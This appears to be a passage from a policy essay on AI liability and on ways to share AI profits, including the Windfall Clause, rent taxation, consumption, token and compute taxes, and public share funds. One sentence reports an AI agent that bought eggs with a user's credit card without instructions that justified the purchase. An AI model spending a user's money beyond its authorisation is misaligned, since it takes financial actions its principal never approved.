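A company that owes damages passes the cost on to its shareholders, workers or customers. How much victims gain depends partly on whether they are also customers. Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to use an AI system, such as a client who replaces a lawyer with one, from people who have no choice, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. If the law gives the client a right to $100 more in expected damages, the developer can raise its price by about $100. The client is then paying for insurance they may not want. The cyclist buys nothing from the developer, so the developer can't recover the damages by charging the cyclist more.

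Even then, the money may not come from the rich. If a developer raises prices to recover an extra $3 million of damages from 300,000 subscribers, each pays $10 more, whatever their income. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about taxes meant to correct harmful behaviour. The burden may fall on the wrong people, but such taxes often work by raising prices, which leads people to buy less of the harmful product. The same is true of damages equal to the harm. But if damages are meant to take money from rich owners, passing them on to customers defeats that purpose.

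Lawsuits are also a haphazard way to choose who receives the money. In Weil's drug trial, 100 people share $2 billion because the system happened to harm them. That would be a strange way to reduce poverty, since the same sum would give $2,000 each to a million poor households. This is a serious objection to valuing large awards for their effect on inequality, but not to Weil's position, since his aim is deterrence.

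Strict liability may even leave potential victims worse off. Many people already have health insurance that would pay their hospital bills after an accident. If AI companies have to insure against the same bills and add the premiums to their prices, customers with health insurance pay for the same cover twice. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict enterprise liability (strict liability for businesses) would greatly increase this duplication. People would lose overall if the extra insurance cost them more than the improvement in safety was worth. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about whether AI liability is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, but insurance that companies can buy may still duplicate cover that people already have.

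Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, draws the opposite conclusion for physical injuries. Health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have little financial reason to avoid them. Including the cost of injuries in the product's price would correct this. Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no need to prove fault. The scheme would not cover investment losses, because a market crash hits everyone at once and is uninsurable. The proposal is compatible with the preference for taxes in Logue's 2004 article with Avraham and Fortus, because it is justified by deterrence and insurance, not redistribution.

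### Whether a charge for harm should depend on income

Liability that raises the price of an AI service could take a larger share of income from poor users than from rich ones, which might seem a reason to set damages below the harm. Economists have studied the same question for carbon taxes, which also take a larger share of poorer households' incomes.

Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025) show in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* that the best carbon tax depends on why rich and poor households buy different things. If they do so only because the rich have more to spend, the double distortion argument carries over, with too much pollution as the extra waste. The best carbon tax then equals the harm from emissions, even though it weighs more heavily on the poor. But if people with high earning ability would buy more polluting goods than others even on the same income,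 buying those goods reveals something about ability that income does not. A carbon tax above the harm can then redistribute with less waste than a steeper income tax. If people with low earning ability have the stronger taste for polluting goods, the tax should be below the harm.

To tell these cases apart, Craig and colleagues compared the spending of 46,918 US households at different incomes. They also asked 1,448 people how their spending would change if they had more money. The two patterns matched closely, which suggests that differences in income explain most of the differences in spending. If carbon does $200 of harm per ton, a tax equal to the harm would be about 40 cents per dollar spent on fuel and electricity. Differences in taste lowered the best single rate by only 0.2 cents. If the rate could vary with income, it would be about 1.5 cents below the harm for households on about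 $100,000 and about 3 cents above it for those on about $250,000. The results rely on what people said they would do with extra money.

Craig and colleagues did not study AI, and its users may be different. If rich people use AI more only because they can afford it, their reasoning gives no reason to set damages above or below the harm. If highly able people would use it more at any income, a somewhat higher charge could be justified, and a tax on AI use could collect it without distorting developers' precautions. Weil thinks liability suits AI harms better than a tax does. The risk from a particular AI model is hard to estimate in advance, unlike the damage from a ton of carbon, which is relatively easy to estimate. Injuries from AI are also easier to trace to their source than carbon damage is to one polluter.

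### Liability as a remedy for wrongs

Another objection is that tort law, the branch of law under which people sue for injuries, exists to right wrongs, not to minimise costs. In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, Shavell judges rules by their total benefits and costs, and deliberately leaves out whether one person has wronged another. *Redistributing Optimally* describes Kaplow and Shavell's *Fairness Versus Welfare* as the most comprehensive account of the welfarist approach, which judges policies by their effects on people's well-being.

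Concern for wrongs can change which AI harms the law covers. Ramakrishnan describes an OpenAI agent that bought $31 of eggs with a user's credit card, though none of the user's instructions justified the purchase. Most of that money went to the shop, so an economist might see the purchase as more a transfer than a loss. Ramakrishnan would expand negligence law to provide redress for economic or emotional injury when an AI model acts much as a human wrongdoer would.

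The government could compensate victims of AI accidents from taxes and fine the developers, which might give them the same incentives as liability at lower legal cost. Someone who thinks the wrongdoer owes a debt to the victim would find this inadequate, because the developer would be paying the state rather than the person it injured.

But the idea of righting wrongs does not support redistributive damages either. It does not easily explain why a participant in Weil's drug trial should receive $20 million for a catastrophe that never happened. It also bases the amount owed on the wrong, not on the wrongdoer's wealth, so a developer that wrongfully causes someone a $1,000 loss owes that person $1,000, whether it is a start-up or one of the richest companies in the world.

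## What the argument implies for sharing AI windfalls

An AI company could become enormously rich without harming anyone, and it would then owe nothing under liability law. Proposals to share such profits range from voluntary promises to taxes and public ownership. The double distortion argument compares taxes with legal rules, so its implications for most of these proposals must be inferred.

### The Windfall Clause

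O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. No company would have to sign. They thought that companies might do so to win goodwill, attract socially conscious researchers and make hostile regulation less likely. They also expected the promise to cost little on average, because a company would owe large sums only if its annual profits exceeded 1% of the world's output. They illustrated the idea with this schedule:

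| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company made a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. It would give nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion ($24 billion) and 20% of the rest ($464 billion). The total of $488 billion is just under 10% of its profit. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits reached the 1% band.

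The money would go to a separate organisation, which would distribute it. O'Keefe and colleagues left the choice of recipients open, but wanted the benefits to reach people of many countries, cultures and income levels, including people who lose their jobs to AI.

The clause is a voluntary promise, not a tax or a rule about conduct. It doesn't change what a developer pays for an accident, so it doesn't distort precautions. A company deciding whether to sign also can't raise income tax instead. The double distortion argument therefore doesn't settle whether the clause is a good idea. That depends on how well the recipients use the money and how much investment the promise discourages.

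The clause's low average cost only partly answers the concern that it would discourage investment. A 1% chance of earning $5 trillion is worth $50 billion on average, and the clause would take $4.9 billion of that. Even though a windfall is unlikely, the company would still lose about 10% of the profit it is investing to earn.

### The case against charging profits

Some critics of the clause argue that redistribution belongs in taxes on individuals' income or consumption, not in a charge on corporate profits. They cite a result that Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley published in the mid-1980s. In their models, the best long-run tax on the return to capital is zero, because taxing it reduces investment, which eventually makes everyone poorer.

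A tax on the return to savings compounds, so it takes a larger share the longer people save. If savings earn 5% a year and the tax takes 30% of that return, a person ends up with 35% less after 30 years than they would without the tax, and 58% less after 60 years. A constant consumption tax takes the same share whenever people spend, so it doesn't penalise those who wait.

The critics also doubt that a company would keep investing once the clause's top rate applied. If the company could not deduct the contribution from its taxable profit, a project that returns 20% before tax would return 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% contribution. Few investors would accept that return for a risky project.

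Defenders of the clause concede that it would discourage some innovation, but think its benefits probably outweigh this. They expect companies that earn windfalls to impose large risks on other people too. A charge on windfalls would then resemble a petrol tax that pays for roads, where the tax each driver pays only roughly matches the wear they cause. They add that it is easier to get promises from a few companies than from everyone who might get rich from AI.

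The comparison with petrol is weak because an AI system's profits may not reflect how dangerous it is. Liability or a tax on the risk itself would target that danger more directly. The critics' alternative is also limited, because only a government can enact an income or consumption tax, whereas a company can sign the clause itself.

### Rents and normal returns

How much a levy on profits discourages investment depends on which profits it takes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, distinguish the normal return, which is the profit needed to induce an investment given its risk, from economic rent, which is any profit above that. Suppose a company needs a profit of at least $10 million to build a data centre, and expects $50 million. A levy of $30 million wouldn't stop it from building, but a levy of $45 million would, because it would leave only $5 million.

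Korinek and Lockwood list several possible sources of rent in an AI economy, including monopoly power, rights to use radio spectrum, and datasets that nobody can replicate. They recommend taxing rents heavily and mostly avoiding taxes on the normal return as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. They base this on optimal tax theory, including the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem, and do not cite Kaplow and Shavell.

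When a risky investment succeeds, it is hard to tell rents from normal returns. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in AI, and investors require an expected return of 20% to take the risk. Nine companies fail and the tenth receives $12 billion. Together, the ten companies received $12 billion on an investment of $10 billion, which is the 20% return investors required, even though the winner's $11 billion profit looks like an enormous rent on its own. If investors had expected a 10% levy on the winner's profit, their expected return would have been 9%, and they would not have invested.

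A cash-flow tax could solve this problem by treating gains and losses alike. At a rate of 50%, the government would in effect pay half of each company's investment and take half of the proceeds. Investors would put in $5 billion and receive $6 billion, still a return of 20%. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating gains and losses equally is hard in practice. The Windfall Clause doesn't do so, since it takes money from winners and gives losers nothing.

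### Laws that divide a surplus

In *Law, Taxes, Inequality, and Surplus*, Guttentag responds directly to Kaplow and Shavell, arguing that there is no reason to presume taxes are better when a law only divides a surplus, meaning value in excess of cost.

The main example is a world where valuable, harmless meteorites fall and roll across several people's land. The law could give each meteorite to the owner of the land where it stops, or to the poorest person whose land it crossed. Giving it to the poorest person discourages work, because people who earn more are less likely to receive a meteorite. But it causes no second distortion, since nobody can attract a meteorite.

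Guttentag then compares this rule with a tax on a $100 meteorite, using invented figures. Each approach costs $5 in lost work. The tax does $18 of good because it can help the neediest people anywhere, while the rule does $15 of good. But the tax costs $15 to administer and the rule costs $8. Society therefore loses $2 from the tax and gains $2 from the rule. Different figures could reverse the result, and Guttentag claims only that neither approach should be presumed better.

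AI profits mostly fail this test. Guttentag assumes that nobody can invest to improve their chance of getting a meteorite, but AI companies spend heavily to improve their chance of large profits. A law that gave those profits to poor people would discourage the spending that produces them. The exception fits better where AI raises the value of something its owner did nothing to create, such as land that happens to suit a data centre.

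Spending merely to beat a rival may also matter. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion trying to launch the same product a month before the other, and the winner gains $20 billion of sales that the loser would otherwise have made. Customers gain little from the race, and a smaller prize would reduce the waste. Guttentag cites the law of salvage, under which people who rescue a ship receive somewhat more than their costs but not necessarily the full value of what they save. But a tax on the winner's profit could also shrink the prize, so such waste is no reason to prefer a legal rule.

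### If work becomes a smaller part of the economy

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, inequality comes from differences in earning ability, and the main drawback of reducing it is that people work less. AI could undermine both assumptions. If machines do most of the work, inequality will depend more on who owns capital, and taxes on wages will raise less money.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of the economy's output:

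maximum revenue = (1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

Here a is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, and e is the elasticity of labour supply, which measures how strongly people respond to take-home pay. If e is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay leads people to work about 5% less. Workers receive 1 − a of output, so a tax on wages can't raise more than that, and the denominator allows for the work that people give up because of the tax. With e at 0.5, the formula gives:

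| Capital's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 9.5% |

All US taxes together now raise about 25% of national output. By this formula, a tax on wages could not raise that percentage once capital's share exceeded about 71%. Revenue in dollars might still grow, because AI could make the economy much larger.

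Capital's share may never rise that far. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine four scenarios for the US budget over 30 years. In the most disruptive one, all the extra income goes to owners of capital, but the number of workers falls by only 6%. Most people would still have jobs, and high taxes on wages would still discourage work.

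If work loses its importance, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on everything people buy is equivalent to taking 20% of their wages and 20% of the wealth they start with. Someone who lives on inherited shares therefore pays a consumption tax, even though they would pay no tax on wages. When hardly anyone works for pay, a consumption tax can also be high without discouraging much work.

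They also show that a government could replace a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax, keep the incentive to work unchanged and leave everyone at least as well off. Their argument assumes that people have similar tastes and can borrow freely. It resembles Kaplow and Shavell's proof, which also holds the incentive to work fixed while removing another distortion.

People may evade high consumption taxes or avoid them by doing more for themselves. A tax on dishwashers, for instance, encourages people to wash dishes by hand. The resulting losses grow roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples them. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect a revival of taxes that differ by good. For example, a government can't tax the time people spend on a hobby, but it can tax the equipment at a higher rate. Today, most economists think the gain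 from varying rates in this way is too small to justify the complexity.

A consumption tax would also raise little if AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvested nearly all the profits. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly, including its normal return. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

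None of this strengthens the case for redistributive legal rules. If taxes could redistribute without discouraging work, there would be even less reason to accept the wasteful precautions that such rules cause. The choice of tax would change, however, because an income tax that falls mainly on wages would no longer reach most of the income.

### Steering technology

A government could also try to influence which technologies companies develop. Korinek and Lockwood describe a 2025 paper in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue for taxing technologies that replace workers, such as robots, when redistribution is costly. Companies would then put more effort into tools that make workers more productive, and wages would rise.

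Some policies change wages, which is a real challenge to the idea that policy should aim at efficiency and leave distribution to income taxes. In Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 model, each person's earning ability is fixed, so a policy can't change wages. Suppose a robot tax wastes $10 million of output but raises low wages by $50 million. If moving $50 million through the tax-and-transfer system would waste a third of it, or about $17 million, the robot tax wastes less. Higher wages also reward work, unlike a benefit that shrinks as a person earns more.

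The benefit of steering technology towards workers depends on predicting which inventions will help them, and a government that guesses wrong may slow useful technology without raising wages. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering stops being effective once AI has made most labour nearly worthless.

### What current proposals would distort

Many proposals would tax AI's inputs or outputs. A token tax falls on the text and other output that AI models generate. Korinek and Lockwood support it for use by consumers, where it works like a sales tax. If it also covered businesses, a company might keep using a slower, more expensive method to avoid the tax. A compute tax falls on AI hardware, so it discourages companies from building data centres. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve it for an economy in which AI systems control much of the capital.

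Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are more sceptical of token taxes. They expect AI software to become so abundant that it earns a shrinking share of income, while the computers and robots that run it earn a growing share. They therefore favour taxing capital, or giving everyone an unsellable right to part of its income. Their model shows how each policy affects inequality, but they deliberately leave out how people decide to save and invest, so it can't show whether the reduction in inequality is worth the lost investment.

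Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. If a company with 90 shares issued 10 more to the public, its existing owners would keep 90% of the company. A public fund could hold and vote the shares, or the government could give them directly to individuals. The public would own too little to control the company. Unlike an income tax, this tax would collect something from companies that do not yet make a profit.

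An unexpected tax on shares would do little damage, because it would fall on investments owners had already made. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz would also apply the tax to companies that start building AI later. People who invest in those companies would pay the full cost but give up part of the return, including part of the normal return. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that investment would fall, but consider this less serious than the harm AI is already doing.

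A public fund that buys shares at the market price avoids this problem, since it contributes money like any other investor. Korinek and Lockwood favour such funds partly as insurance, because the shares would gain value if AI transformed the economy, the same situation in which wage taxes would raise less. But the taxes that pay for the shares may discourage work or investment.

| Measure | What it mainly discourages |
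|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | Buying AI services instead of other things |
| Token tax on businesses | Using AI where it is the cheapest method |
| Compute tax | Building data centres |
| Tax paid in shares | Investing in future AI companies |
| Fund that buys shares | Whatever the taxes that finance it discourage |

Several US proposals follow these patterns. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock. The tax's effect on investment would depend on whether investors believed that Congress would never repeat it. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, financed by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental projects. An OpenAI policy paper revives an idea from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a fund that would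 distribute the gains from owning AI capital. The distortion from any such fund would depend on how the fund acquired the capital.

Sceptics argue that taxes on robots and automation are hard to define, administer and justify. A tax on "AI companies" would also be hard to define, because nearly every large company may soon use AI, and it would reward those that avoided the label. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the US Treasury write the definition and revise it as companies found ways around it. A general tax on rents would not need such a definition, because it would apply whether a company's rents came from AI or from oil.

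### Profits that cross borders

The double distortion argument assumes a single government that can tax everyone a policy affects. A few companies in a few countries may earn most of the profits from AI, while people all over the world lose work to it. If a US company's translation software replaces translators in Kenya, Kenya can't tax the company's American shareholders, and the US government has little political reason to compensate Kenyans. O'Keefe and colleagues add that automation could prevent poor countries from using cheap labour to grow their economies.

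National proposals could even widen the gap. Bearer-Friend and Polcz favor the fact that a tax paid in the parent company's shares reaches profits earned abroad. But if the US government held the shares, Americans would receive part of what the company earned from Kenyan customers.

Countries without large AI companies could tax the AI services their residents buy, although companies might pass much of that tax on in higher prices. Growiec and colleagues mention another option, which is to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in the country, so that companies can't avoid contributing by moving their capital elsewhere. They think most measures would work better with international coordination, since owners could otherwise move capital to countries with lower taxes.

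A country that can't tax the owners of foreign AI companies could tax the companies' local sales instead. This could raise the same money as awarding damages above the harm the companies cause, without distorting their precautions.

The case for the Windfall Clause is strongest here, because a company can promise money to people whom its own government would never tax it to help. If the company in the 2060 example gave its $488 billion to the world's poorest billion people, each would receive $488. They could not vote for a larger share, and would receive nothing from companies that had not signed it.
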